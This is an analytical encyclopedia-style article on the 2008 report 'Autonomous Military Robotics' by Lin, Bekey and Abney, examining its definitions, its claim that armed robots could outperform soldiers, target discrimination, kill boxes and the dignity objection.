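# "Autonomous Military Robotics: Risk, Ethics, and Design": the 2008 report for the US Office of Naval Research

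## The report, its authors and the military robots of 2008

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), by Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney, is a report of about 110 pages on the ethics and risks of military robots, especially armed ones that can act without a human at the controls. The authors worked at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo and wrote it for the US Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the Navy. They describe the military robots of the time, compare ways of programming a robot to act ethically, and set out the laws of war that such a robot would have to obey. Later chapters cover legal responsibility, acceptable risk, and 24 problems that the authors wanted engineers, officers and policymakers to face early. Much of this subject is now discussed under the term "autonomous weapons", which means weapons that, once activated, select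 and attack targets without further human action.

### Authors, money and release

Lin and Abney were philosophers. Lin directed the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, the Cal Poly research group that issued the report. Bekey was the engineer. According to the group's press release, *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), he had founded the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California and written the book *Autonomous Robots* (2005). In the interview *Robots and Ethics* (2010), Bekey traced his interest in the field to his doctorate on mathematical models of human operators, in which he tried to model how a pilot turns what he sees into a movement of the control stick.

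Two Office of Naval Research awards paid for the work, and the group retained three consultants. Colin Allen of Indiana University and Wendell Wallach of Yale had just published *Moral Machines*, a book on teaching robots right from wrong. Peter Asaro of Rutgers contributed to the chapter on legal responsibility. The authors also thank others for discussions, including Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech, who was designing ethical control software for the Army; John Canning, who worked at a Navy weapons centre; and Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow, who had both published objections to robots in war.

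The report is dated 20 December 2008, and the group released it on 2 February 2009. Version 1.0.4, an early public copy, lists only one of the two awards and misnames the university on its title page as "California State Polytechnic University". Version 1.0.9 corrects both errors.

The report received some press attention, but not much. The blog Moral Machines, in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2009), reported the news a day early, and KurzweilAI, in *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots to be Released* (2009), reprinted much of the press release. Coverage in *The Times* of London prompted the technology writer Nicholas Carr to discuss the report at length in *The artificial morality of the robot warrior*, on the blog Rough Type, where he repeated the mistaken university name. Carr found the chapter on programming fascinating, but thought the authors had skipped the deeper question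 of whether anyone can separate ethics from emotion at all, given that they counted a robot's lack of emotion as a moral advantage. The university's repository record for Lin and Bekey's *Autonomous Military Robotics* shows two news mentions and two blog mentions, against roughly 24,300 downloads. These automatic counts probably miss a good deal of press from 2009, and not everyone who downloads a report reads it, but the gap suggests that the report found its audience slowly and mostly outside the newspapers.

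### What the authors wanted

Lin and colleagues write that their purpose is "not to encumber research" on military robots but to help guide it responsibly. They begin with what they call the presumptive case for such machines, which objections must then overcome: fewer dead soldiers, faster decisions, and no fear or rage that could lead to war crimes. They also say they hope an early discussion of risk will prevent a public backlash like the one that stalled the genetically modified food industry.

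*Autonomous Military Robotics* directs its main criticism at the *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*, the Defense Department's 25-year plan for vehicles without crews. It says that the word "ethics" never appears in the roadmap and that the only mention of risk is a single sentence on privacy. The department had focused the plan on fielding new capabilities, setting joint standards and controlling costs. But the claim about risk goes too far, because the same page of the report quotes a passage from the roadmap that calls armed unmanned systems "highly controversial" and asks for patience while each one's reliability is proved. So the planners had noticed that armed robots might go wrong, even if they treated this only as an engineering matter.

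### Robots, autonomy and the land mine

The report defines a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, where the thinking has to be "deliberative, non-mechanical". It calls a machine autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can operate in the real world without any external control, at least in some areas of operation and for extended periods.

The authors adapted their definition of autonomy from a simpler one in Bekey's book, adding the clauses about activation and areas of operation. They do not count programmers and designers as a source of external control, because otherwise every machine would be under external control. A robot can therefore be autonomous even if its program fixes in advance everything it will do under given conditions. The definition does not depend on free will, and the authors set aside the question of moral responsibility.

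The Pentagon's definition of an unmanned vehicle covers powered vehicles that people operate "autonomously or remotely", which would include a child's remote-controlled car. Lin and colleagues do not count the car as a robot, because it makes no decisions and the person holding the control directs every movement.

The Predator is harder to classify. This Air Force aircraft could carry Hellfire missiles, and it flew itself to a set of coordinates while an operator in Nevada or Germany decided whether to fire. It counts as a robot because it navigated itself, and the phrase "at least in some areas of operation" lets it count as partly autonomous too. A machine can therefore qualify by steering itself, although most of the moral worry is about who decides to kill. By the later definition given above, the Predator of 2008 was not an autonomous weapon.

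Land mines are hard to classify under the report's definitions. A mine senses weight and acts by exploding, but only a pressure switch connects the two, so it does not think and is not a robot. (If it were, the authors point out, a trip wire would be one too.) Read literally, the report's definition of autonomy fits a mine very well, since a buried mine can operate for years with nobody controlling it. The authors are inconsistent on this point. In their survey of military robots they allow that mines "may be considered as autonomous", but in a note to the appendix they call it "incoherent" to ascribe autonomy to an unthinking object such as a land mine or a toaster.

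In that note, the authors answer Patrick Hew of Australia's defence science organisation, who measured autonomy by how long a system runs before it checks back with a human. On his scale an armed mine has infinite autonomy and a fully remote-controlled machine has none. The authors object that the ethical questions come from a machine's ability to make choices nobody foresaw, and a mine makes no choices. This is a good reason to exclude mines, but the definition should include it and doesn't. Instead, the authors' reasoning is nearly circular, because they explain "thinking" as including some degree of autonomy and then deny the mine autonomy because it does not think. They are also inconsistent about torpedoes, which they count as unmanned underwater vehicles with "some degree of autonomy" in the chapter on current systems but exclude from the class of robots in the appendix.

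Every robot is therefore autonomous to some degree, which makes "autonomous robot" strictly redundant. The authors admit this but keep the phrase to mean a robot with more autonomy than usual, leaving the reader to judge from context how much more.

### What was in the field

The report opens with robots hunting terrorists in caves and serving as front-line infantry, but the robots in service in 2008 mostly dealt with bombs. Lin and colleagues cite news reports that the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, and that these had neutralised 10,000 improvised explosive devices by 2007. The Department of Defense's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009) put the number of ground vehicles alone at more than 6,000. The Heritage Foundation's *The Pentagon's Robots* describes soldiers controlling them from a distance to disarm roadside bombs and scout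 dangerous ground. A typical model was the PackBot, which was small enough to fit in a backpack.

A few ground robots carried weapons. SWORDS, a tracked machine of about 150 pounds, could carry a machine gun, a grenade launcher or anti-tank rockets. It could drive itself toward a target by satellite navigation, but a soldier fired its weapons from a safe distance. Its successor, MAARS, weighed more than twice as much and worked the same way. The Predator and the larger Reaper drones were flying extensively over Afghanistan. The case for autonomy was strongest at sea, because radio travels badly through water and underwater vehicles cannot rely on it for continual instructions. One Boeing vehicle could leave a submarine's torpedo tube, survey the sea floor for mines for up to 60 hours and return to the submarine.

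The exceptions were guns that stayed in one place. The Navy's Phalanx gun could find and shoot down incoming missiles without human approval. South Korea had the SGR-A1, a Samsung sentry robot with a machine gun, designed for the Demilitarized Zone on the border with the North. A soldier could fire it, or it could fire on its own. Its designers did not have to make it tell friend from foe, because the army presumed that anyone who entered the zone was an enemy.

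The authors judged that no fielded system in their inventory had "full autonomy in a wide context". Navigation was more advanced. In 2005 driverless vehicles crossed stretches of the Mojave Desert in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and in 2007 others drove through mock city traffic while obeying traffic laws.

### Pressures, and two targets from Congress

Lin and colleagues give seven reasons for writing about autonomous killing machines before they were widely fielded. Three favour more robots. Militaries wanted machines for "dull, dirty, and dangerous" jobs, Congress had set deadlines, and surveys of American troops in Iraq had found misconduct that robots might reduce. The other four are reasons for care. Military robots had already malfunctioned, in one case killing nine South African soldiers. Civilian computer systems had failed too, as in the 2003 blackout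 across the eastern United States and Canada. The public had learned from films and novels to expect the worst. Programs had grown to millions of lines, written by teams in which nobody knew the whole program, so no one could be certain what a given command would do.

The authors add that learning makes a robot even less predictable, because if designers could predict what it would learn, they would simply program that in. This reasoning is slightly incomplete, since engineers also use learning when they know exactly what result they want but cannot write down the rule for it. Even without this argument, a robot that learns may surprise its makers.

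The authors rely a good deal on two deadlines set by Congress. They write that a third of all operational deep-strike aircraft, those meant to hit targets far behind enemy lines, "must be unmanned" by 2010, and a third of all ground combat vehicles by 2015. They feared that the deadlines would cause a rush to market and that badly designed robots would get people killed.

The source is section 220 of the U.S. Congress' *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001*. The report treats the section as an order, and *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007), a post on Military.com, also says that Congress "mandated" the aircraft share. The Department of Defense's 2009 roadmap describes the section more mildly, as two "goals" with "should" in place of "must". It applies the ground target only to the vehicles of Future Combat Systems, an Army modernisation programme that the Pentagon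 cancelled later that year. Neither target required autonomy. "Unmanned" means only that nobody is on board, so a remotely piloted aircraft would have counted.

Congress kept pushing. In 2006 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed that no new programme for a crewed weapon should start without certification that an uncrewed one could not do the job (quoted in *senators love robots*, 2006). The defence act for 2007 then required the Pentagon to write a policy that included a preference for unmanned systems in new purchases.

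Lin and colleagues thought in 2008 that the armed forces were visibly "implementing the Congressional mandate", but for ground vehicles this turned out to be wrong. Around 2020 FedScoop, a news site on government technology, listed the ground target among those the military had missed, though it loosely described the goal as 30 percent of all Army vehicles. The Army's next serious attempt was the Robotic Combat Vehicle, a scout and escort for crewed vehicles. Even this was to have human operators riding in other vehicles nearby, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Army had decided that year not to sign a contract for it, so that it could spend the money elsewhere. That August, ten years after the deadline, the Army was asking industry for prototypes of a cheaper commercial vehicle,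 according to Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort*. By June 2026 its interest had shifted toward small ground robots like those used in Ukraine, according to Small Wars Journal's *Army looks to small UGVs as Ukraine war reshapes battlefield robotics* (2026).

The military almost certainly missed the aircraft target as well. The one unmanned bomber that Lin and colleagues describe, a folding-wing aircraft for carriers, was still in development two years before the deadline, and the Pentagon's 2009 roadmap lists the Navy's carrier aircraft as a demonstration project. Nobody could have gone from that stage to a third of a strike fleet by 2010. The fear of a rush may still have been justified, since two wars were creating strong demand for robots, but the Congressional deadlines were weak evidence for it.

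### The laws of war in outline

The authors want robots, whatever their abilities, to obey the same rules as soldiers. The laws of war, or law of armed conflict, are the international rules on when states may use force and how they may fight. They grew out of just-war theory, a long philosophical tradition that treats these two questions separately. *Jus ad bellum* covers the decision to go to war. Among other things, the cause must be just and war must be the last resort. *Jus in bello* covers conduct during the fighting. A soldier who took part in the massacre of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai committed a war crime whether or not the Vietnam War itself was just. A third, newer branch, *jus post bellum*, covers occupation, prisoners and making peace.

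Since robots will not be declaring wars any time soon, the report concentrates on conduct, where two duties matter most.

Discrimination, which lawyers also call distinction, is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and never to attack civilians intentionally. It does not forbid every action that kills civilians, because then no war could be lawful. The report explains this with an old principle, the doctrine of double effect. An attack that will foreseeably kill civilians may be permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the civilian deaths are not the means to the military gain, the gain is important enough to outweigh the deaths, and the attacker does not intend them. On this view, an army may bomb a military base where cooks and doctors also work, but it should spare the civilian sleeping quarters and attack when few civilians are about.

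Proportionality is the duty not to cause harm that is excessive for the military aim. The report gives the example of a hill held by the enemy, where artillery is acceptable but a nuclear weapon that wipes out everything within 100 square kilometres is not. It describes the robot's task as computing the least force that will achieve the goal. This confuses proportionality with military necessity, a separate legal rule against using more force than the job needs. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and this can be true even of an attack that uses the least possible force. To apply that test, a programmer would need a way to weigh lives against military advantage, and nobody has agreed numbers for this.

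Rules of engagement are a military's own orders about when and how its troops may use force in a particular mission. They are narrower and more practical than the laws of war, and they change from mission to mission. They can be stricter than those laws but cannot permit what the laws forbid. The authors give an example they consider arguably unlawful, an order allowing troops to strike across the border of a country they are not at war with, even when nobody there has attacked them.

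### The 24 issues

After defining these terms, the authors list their worries together and credit Arkin for discussions of many of them. They do not rank the entries or present the list as complete, and its groups overlap. For instance, telling soldiers from civilians is a legal duty, but they list it as a technical problem. In one entry, which bears on the report itself, they ask whether a military might use ethicists' work as cover for going ahead regardless.

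| Group | Issues |
| --- | --- |
| Legal (3) | Unclear responsibility; refusing an order; soldiers' consent to risks |
| Just-war (3) | Attack decisions; lower barriers to war; imprecision in the laws of war and rules of engagement |
| Technical (6) | Discriminating among targets; the first-generation problem (fatal errors that come to light only in use); robots running amok; unauthorised overrides; competing ethical frameworks; coordinated attacks |
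| Human-robot (4) | Effect on squad cohesion; robots' self-defence; winning hearts and minds; "comfort" robots (sex robots for troops) |
| Societal (5) | Counter-tactics in asymmetric war; proliferation; space race; dependency on technology; civil security and privacy |
| Other and future (3) | Co-opting of ethics work by the military; robot rights; the precautionary principle (halting research until the risks are under control) |

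## The standard of doing better than human soldiers

The moral case for armed robots in *Autonomous Military Robotics* rests on a comparison. Lin and colleagues set aside the question of whether anyone could build a robot that always acts rightly, and ask only whether a robot could behave better than the soldiers it replaces. They never state the whole argument in one place, but it has five steps:

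1. Soldiers break the laws of war often enough to matter.
2. Many of these violations come from fear, anger, revenge, exhaustion or the wish to stay alive, and a robot has none of these.
3. A robot programmed to follow the laws of war could therefore break them less often than soldiers do.
4. Nobody demands perfection from soldiers, so it is unreasonable to demand it from robots. A robot only has to be no worse than a soldier.
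5. Once robots reach that level, there will be "little moral justification to keep them sidelined".

At one point the report goes further and suggests that the laws of war might then "permit or even demand" autonomous robots. Armies would drop the "eyes on target" requirement that a human see the target, directly or by camera, before a weapon fires.

The report is inconsistent about how high the bar is. In the introduction, a robot should do better than humans, but in the chapter on risk, its mistakes need only be no worse on average than those of a typical soldier. A robot that merely matches soldiers would save the lives of the troops it replaces but would not reduce war crimes, and reducing them is half of the case for building it. The report also begins by calling this a "low standard to satisfy" and ends by admitting that there are "daunting challenges" in meeting it. The later view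 is more plausible, for reasons given in the report's own discussion of how a robot would recognise its targets.

The fifth step also assumes that nothing else counts against robots. The report contradicts this, since many of the 24 issues it lists, such as who is responsible for a robot's crimes, would remain even if robots behaved very well.

### Arkin's part

The standard comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. Lin and colleagues follow his 2007 technical report in treating infallibility as the wrong goal for now. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney 2009), a shorter paper based on the 2008 report, repeats the standard and the credit to Arkin almost word for word.

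Arkin had Army funding to develop an "artificial conscience", software meant to keep an armed robot within the rules of war, and to run an online opinion survey. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin asked roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public which jobs they would accept being done by a human soldier, by a robot under a soldier's control and by an autonomous robot. They had 430 usable responses. Averaged over six jobs, 85% of respondents accepted the soldier, 73% the controlled robot and 51% the autonomous one.

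This result is a problem for the argument, because Moshkina and Arkin asked respondents to assume that the autonomous robot followed the same rules of engagement as a soldier. If respondents cared only about conduct, the robot and the soldier should have scored about the same. Perhaps many didn't believe the assumption. The gap was small for reconnaissance (91% for the soldier, 85% for the autonomous robot) but large for crowd control (78% against 30%). Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people objected most where a robot might use force on non-combatants. The respondents were volunteers, and more than half had experience in robotics research, so the survey is a poor guide to public opinion.

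### What the Army survey measured

Lin and colleagues base their claim that soldiers often misbehave mainly on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. According to the summary they quote, fewer than half of soldiers and Marines believed that non-combatants deserved respect and dignity, and well over a third would allow torture to save a team member. About 10% said they had unnecessarily mistreated an Iraqi non-combatant. Fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour, and nearly a third had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do, despite having had ethics training.

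According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the commanding general in Iraq asked for a study of his troops' mental health and the care they received, and the team carried it out between 28 August and 3 October 2006. Three earlier surveys in the series had not covered ethics. *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics* says questions on ethics were added because the commander, General George Casey, wanted an assessment of his force's ethical culture.

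Officials said they had chosen the units with the most exposure to combat for the sample, HuffPost reported, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how American soldiers in general thought and behaved. They may still be a reasonable baseline for this argument, because those are the units where an army would most want to put robots.

The wording of the questions matters too. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* quotes the statement about dignity as "All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect". Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed, according to JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007). But a soldier who had seen insurgents pose as civilians might object to the word "all" without approving of abuse. According to Human Rights First, 17% of each group agreed with a much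 harsher statement in the survey, that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. At least 36% of the soldiers therefore agreed with neither statement.

The 10% figure is broader than it looks in the report, where Lin and colleagues quote a sentence that leaves out property damage. JURIST quotes the finding as "mistreating noncombatants or damaging property when it was not necessary", so it would include a soldier who needlessly broke down a door.

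Whether troops said they would report a comrade depended on what the comrade had done. According to HuffPost, slightly more than half of the soldiers and fewer than half of the Marines said they would report a comrade for killing or wounding an innocent civilian. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, lists as an argument for autonomous weapons that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report such an act. These figures seem to come from subtracting the percentages who said in 2006 that they would report it from 100%. If so, they may count people who were unsure as people who would not report.

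Lin and colleagues note similar results in the next survey, the U.S. Army Office of the Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008), so the finding was not limited to one year. The first step of the argument therefore holds, at least for troops in heavy combat. These questions cover attitudes and deliberate misconduct, though, and don't measure how often soldiers shoot the wrong person by mistake. A machine without emotions would do well on the things the survey covered, but the survey provides no human error rate for judging whether it would also make fewer mistakes.

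The reporting figures also support using unarmed robots with cameras. Lin and colleagues suggest that robots could act as "unblinking observers" whose presence would deter atrocities, and a robot wouldn't need weapons to do that.

The soldiers' record can also change. According to *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics*, combat experience affected soldiers' conduct toward non-combatants more than post-traumatic stress did, and poor training and poor unit discipline were key indicators of misconduct. An army can improve both. In one Army programme, unit leaders taught battlefield ethics to deployed soldiers. The share who reported unnecessary damage to private property fell from 13.6% before the training to 5.0% after it, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. Other changes between the two surveys may have contributed, and soldiers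 who have just had ethics training know what answers their superiors want. Still, if training is even half as effective as these figures suggest, the standard robots have to beat is higher than the conduct of soldiers in 2006.

### Double intention, and machines that can afford to wait

The advantage discussed so far is that the robot would not be cruel. Arkin also gives a reason to think it might kill fewer civilians by accident.

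The doctrine of double effect can excuse civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend. The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought this let attackers off too easily, because it is easy to avoid intending a death while doing nothing to prevent it. He therefore asked for a second intention, which is that attackers also try to reduce the danger to civilians and accept some extra danger to themselves to do so. Lin and colleagues call this the principle of double intention.

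Suppose a patrol takes fire from a house in a village. The soldiers could destroy the house from a kilometre away at almost no risk to themselves, or they could move closer to find out which room the shots are coming from, and perhaps lose someone. Double effect might allow them to destroy the house if stopping the gunman is important enough, but double intention favours moving closer.

Walzer borrowed the idea of due care from liability law, and Lin and colleagues complain that it gives no clear answer in practice about how much risk soldiers must take to spare civilians. It is unclear, for example, whether a pilot whose bombs land within a few feet of the target takes due care by staying high and safe, or whether soldiers must fight at close quarters whenever that would spare civilians. Walzer does not give a distance or a level of accuracy, and a programmer would need something like that.

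A robot might make better decisions than a soldier about when to shoot. A soldier who sees a figure running at him in poor light has a strong reason to fire, because he may die if he waits and the figure turns out to be an enemy. A robot can move closer for a better look and hold its fire until it is sure, because if it waits too long, the army loses only a machine. Commanders may not want to lose an expensive robot, which complicates the later question of whether robots should defend themselves, but they would presumably risk a robot sooner than a soldier.

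This is a good argument for robots, but not particularly for autonomous ones, because an operator who steers an armed robot from a safe place also has nothing to fear and can wait just as long. Lin and colleagues expect an autonomous robot close to the target to eventually do as well as the operator, or better, because a remotely operated weapon fires some time after the operator pulls the trigger, and the connection may fail. They may be right, but their prediction is about how well machines will recognise people, which was one of the things machines did worst in 2008.

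### Telling fighters from civilians

"Autonomous Military Robotics" calls discrimination between combatants and non-combatants "one of the most urgent" challenges. Its chapter on risk treats this as nearly a condition for deployment, saying there will be "serious moral qualms" about using robots until they pose no greater risk to non-combatants than soldiers do.

A robot could not rely on uniforms to identify lawful targets, because insurgents dress as civilians, and a uniformed soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. It would have to work out what people are doing and what they are about to do. Lin and colleagues cite several experts who thought this too difficult, including Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow, but reply that soldiers find it difficult too and ask why machines should have to meet a standard that humans do not.

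"Autonomous Military Robotics" illustrates the problem with a robot that enters a building known to harbour terrorists. A girl runs straight at the robot, chasing a ball that is rolling toward it, and the robot might not know to hold its fire. The report argues that a soldier full of adrenaline might shoot her too, and that the robot may be less likely to because it does not overreact out of fear.

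This answer confuses two kinds of error. The soldier errs because he panics. With a second to think, he would see a child with a ball, and he knows without any training that children chase balls. The robot may not recognize a child playing at all, and if its software classifies a small figure approaching fast as an attacker, it will shoot her without any panic. Lack of fear helps only if the robot can already identify what is in front of it.

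Double intention offers a better defence of the report's conclusion. The robot doesn't need to understand the game if it can accept the risk of doing nothing. A rule against firing at anyone who has not fired first would save the girl, and an army could give that rule to a robot more easily than to a frightened nineteen-year-old. But a suicide bomber would then be able to reach the robot and anyone near it, so the rule suits a robot working alone much better than one clearing a building beside soldiers.

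### Three ways around the problem

Nobody could solve the problem of discrimination in 2008, so Lin and colleagues suggest four ways to use armed robots without solving it. One is to give the robot no means of self-defence so that it acts more cautiously, which relates to how a robot should treat its own side. The other three limit where the robot may fight, what it may shoot at, and which weapons it may use.

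The first is the kill box, an area in which everyone is presumed to be a legitimate target. The report, citing Sharkey, describes regions of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled. Friendly troops would stay out or wear a sensor that the robot could detect. For quieter places, Lin and colleagues imagine guarded zones where everybody knows that the robot will treat trespassers as enemies. Lin and colleagues compare the danger to that of guard dogs.

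The word "presumably" is a problem because people who are old, sick or looking after someone often stay behind when a town becomes a battlefield, and staying does not make them combatants. The comparison with guard dogs is also weak, since a dog may bite a child who climbs the fence but seldom kills her, and its handler can call it off. "Autonomous Military Robotics" asks for safeguards against this accident but does not describe any.

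"Autonomous Military Robotics" also suggests that kill boxes could serve as a training ground where engineers perfect the machines. Engineers could test navigation and aiming accuracy there, but they would learn very little about discrimination, because with hardly any civilians present, the machines would have few chances to mistake one for a fighter.

John Canning, the Navy engineer, proposed that robots should target weapons and not the people holding them. A fighter who refused to drop his rifle would risk injury when the robot destroyed it, but he would have had a choice. Sharkey objected that a robot might mistake an ice cream cone for a weapon and fire on the child pointing it. Lin and colleagues accept that in this case the proposal "merely postpones the discrimination problem", but they think it adds a layer of protection. It does, but even perfect recognition of rifles would not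 be enough to identify fighters in a country where guards and farmers carry them. A shot that destroys a rifle will also often maim the person holding it.

The idea works much better when the target is an unmanned machine. The report includes hostile robots among the permitted targets, and the Navy's Phalanx gun was already shooting at missiles. The more a war consists of machines attacking machines, the less discrimination matters. But the infantry and patrol work described at the start of the report takes place among people.

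The last suggestion is to arm robots only with non-lethal or less-lethal weapons, at least until they prove reliable. Mistakes would then do less harm, since a civilian who is wrongly stunned usually recovers. Lin and colleagues mention this option only briefly and do not examine it. Such a robot would be of little use against soldiers with rifles, and "less lethal" weapons do sometimes kill. It would be best suited to controlling crowds, the role in which respondents to Arkin's survey were least willing to accept an autonomous robot. That survey, however, asked about robots able to kill.

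### How the number of civilians changes the result

An invented example shows why the kill box is attractive and what it depends on. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 people, and its software correctly classifies 95% of the combatants and 95% of the civilians. The table gives the results for a town where 20 of the people are combatants and for a battlefield where 900 are.

| | Town | Battlefield |
| --- | --- | --- |
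| Combatants present | 20 | 900 |
| Civilians present | 980 | 100 |
| Combatants flagged as targets | 19 | 855 |
| Civilians flagged as targets | 49 | 5 |
| Share of flagged people who are combatants | 28% | 99% |

The software is the same in both places, but most of the people it flags in the town are civilians, because civilians far outnumber combatants there. If *p* is the proportion of combatants among the people it meets, the proportion of combatants among those it flags is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)), which falls quickly as *p* gets small. The software could wrongly flag only roughly one civilian in 5,000, instead of one in 20, if 99% of the people it flags in the town are to be combatants.

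So "95% accurate" means little unless we know where the robot will work. The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, but they can ask questions or watch for an hour, and they know that most people in a market are there to shop. Software could use such context too, but the example assumes that it doesn't.

The battlefield column shows fewer civilians flagged as targets only because fewer are present. Each one runs the same 5% risk as a civilian in the town. If the army took the kill box literally and let the robot treat everyone inside as a target, the robot would flag all 100 civilians instead of 5. If the army had also mistaken the town for the battlefield, the robot would treat 980 civilians as targets. A kill box therefore works only if the civilians have left, and somebody has to check that before the robot starts.

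### Recognition in 2025 and 2026

Computer vision has improved enormously since 2008, but the clearest successes in weapons involve targets that nobody would confuse with civilians. *Warfare* gives the example of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, which detects objects by radar and uses features such as their direction and speed to decide whether they are viable targets. In Ukraine, some attack drones can keep following a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. This solves a serious military problem, but when the pilot has already chosen the target, a hit doesn't show that the drone can distinguish legitimate targets from civilians.

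*Warfare* says it was still disputed whether machines can tell people apart well enough to satisfy the law. The entry lists no sources later than 2024, so it is weak evidence about the newest systems. It also notes that weapons rely on much the same computer vision as driverless cars, though with different training data, so companies that improve the cars are also helping to improve the weapons.

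That gives some support to the authors' optimism, since a car that can reliably spot a child behind a ball has solved a good part of their example. It has not solved the rest, because pedestrians do not disguise themselves to fool cars, and a car has to avoid everyone, so it does not need to tell which side they are on. Testing whether robots do better than soldiers would require error rates for both, in the same kind of place, against opponents who try to look like civilians. Hit rates and success against missiles do not measure those errors.

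### Is a soldier the right thing to compare with?

Even with good error rates, an average could hide harm to particular groups. Suppose a robot kills half as many civilians as a platoon would, but nearly all of them are people on crutches, because the software mistakes a crutch for a rifle. The average has improved, but disabled people in that town are worse off than before. A defender of the report could reply that the standard should apply separately to each group and each kind of mistake. This would fit the report's chapter on risk, which asks about particularly vulnerable groups and considers both the severity and the likelihood of harm. But it would make the standard much harder to meet, and the standard would no longer be the simple comparison with a typical soldier that the report uses when it says robots may be deployed.

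Robots with the same software also share the same faults. If one soldier misreads a local gesture as a threat, the soldier next to him may not, but a thousand such robots will all misread it, and an enemy who discovers the fault can exploit it. Soldiers' errors are not independent of each other either, since a badly led unit can go wrong together. Engineers can correct a thousand robots with one update, whereas an army has to train every recruit afresh. But the update comes only after someone has noticed the mistake, and with an armed robot that may be after the first deaths. Whether testing could find such faults earlier is a question for the discussion of acceptable risk.

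The comparison also has a more basic problem. Lin and colleagues set a future robot with excellent sensors and software against a tired and frightened soldier of 2006. But an army with this software could also give it to the soldier. The software could warn him that the person in his sights seems to be a child, or lock the trigger until he looked again. A remote operator could have the same help without being in danger. The autonomous robot would then have to beat a human and a machine working together, a comparison the report does not make.

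The best argument in "Autonomous Military Robotics" for taking humans out of the decision is speed. The report argues that keeping a human involved will soon "seriously degrade battle efficiency", and that robots may judge risks better than an operator thousands of miles away. This is clearly right for a gun defending a ship against missiles, but much less convincing for a robot searching a house, where the robot's whole advantage was that it could wait. The report calls for robots that are both faster and more patient than humans, which is possible, but speed and patience are seldom useful at the same moment.

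The argument also assumes that the army wants to obey the law. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, classes autonomous weapons as a misuse risk, meaning a danger that comes from people who use AI to do harm on purpose. If a commander orders a massacre, some soldiers may refuse. A robot has neither anger nor pity, and it will spare civilians only if its programmers want it to. The claim that a well-programmed robot could outperform a soldier may still hold, but only for armies that would program one well.

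### Killing by machine and human dignity

These objections all concern how many people die, or which people, but another objection would stand even if robots were better than soldiers in every measurable way. On this view, someone killed by an autonomous weapon suffers an additional wrong, because nobody looked at him as a person and decided that he had to die. Instead, a machine matched him to a pattern without being able to understand what he would lose by dying.

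Near the end of the chapter on risk, Lin and colleagues ask whether robots that make ethical decisions might affront human dignity, and whether handing over this responsibility crosses a threshold that must lead to catastrophe. They dismiss both worries together, writing that without more detail such worries appear to commit the "slippery slope" fallacy, the mistake of assuming that one step must lead to disaster.

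That is a reasonable reply to the prediction of catastrophe, but it does not address the point about dignity, which concerns the killing itself rather than its consequences.

There are better replies to the objection that a robot violates human dignity in a special way when it kills. An artillery crew never sees the people it kills, and most critics of robots do not think that every shell violates dignity in this way. A soldier who shoots a prisoner in a rage does, in a sense, see him as a person, but this makes the killing no better. The civilians in the village have the most at stake, and they might well prefer the machine if it were less likely to kill them.

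Defenders of the objection can partly answer the first point. Someone decided to fire the shell at that place and time and could have decided not to, whereas a robot sent out to patrol for a week may kill people no human had in mind. But this answer depends on how specific the human decision was, and a shell fired at a map square may be less specific than a robot sent after one particular vehicle. The villagers' preference is harder to answer. If a robot would kill fewer of them, then anyone who keeps it out of war for the sake of dignity is asking them to accept a greater risk of death for a principle they may not share. That seems too much to ask if the difference is large. If the difference is small or uncertain, as it was in 2008, the objection is stronger, and the report was wrong to dismiss it in a sentence.

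## How to program a robot to act ethically

The comparison with soldiers assumes a robot that follows the laws of war. Lin and colleagues spend a chapter on how engineers might program one. Many of the chapter's discussions come from Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines*, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, so later work that uses the same ideas may have taken them from the book rather than the report.

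Engineers are good at building to a clear specification, but nobody has written one for moral behaviour in general. The armed forces are closer to having one than most employers, because treaties and military codes already govern what soldiers may do. The report therefore also sets aside the worry that morality differs between cultures. Even if it does, the US military would still give its robots its own code, but this doesn't establish that the code is a good one.

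### When designers cannot foresee every case

Suppose a robot guards an ammunition store and can only sound an alarm, lock a door or do nothing. Its designers can think through every situation it is likely to meet and fix its responses in advance. Lin and colleagues say such a robot has operational morality. It never weighs consequences or chooses between conflicting rules, because the people who design and deploy it have done all the moral thinking. A robot with functional morality can assess moral considerations itself and respond to them.

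The report gives three reasons why many robots will need functional morality:

1. Robots are becoming more autonomous.
2. They will meet things their designers could not anticipate, either because the surroundings are complicated or because someone uses them for a job the designers never had in mind.
3. The technology is so complex that engineers cannot predict how a robot will behave when it receives new inputs.

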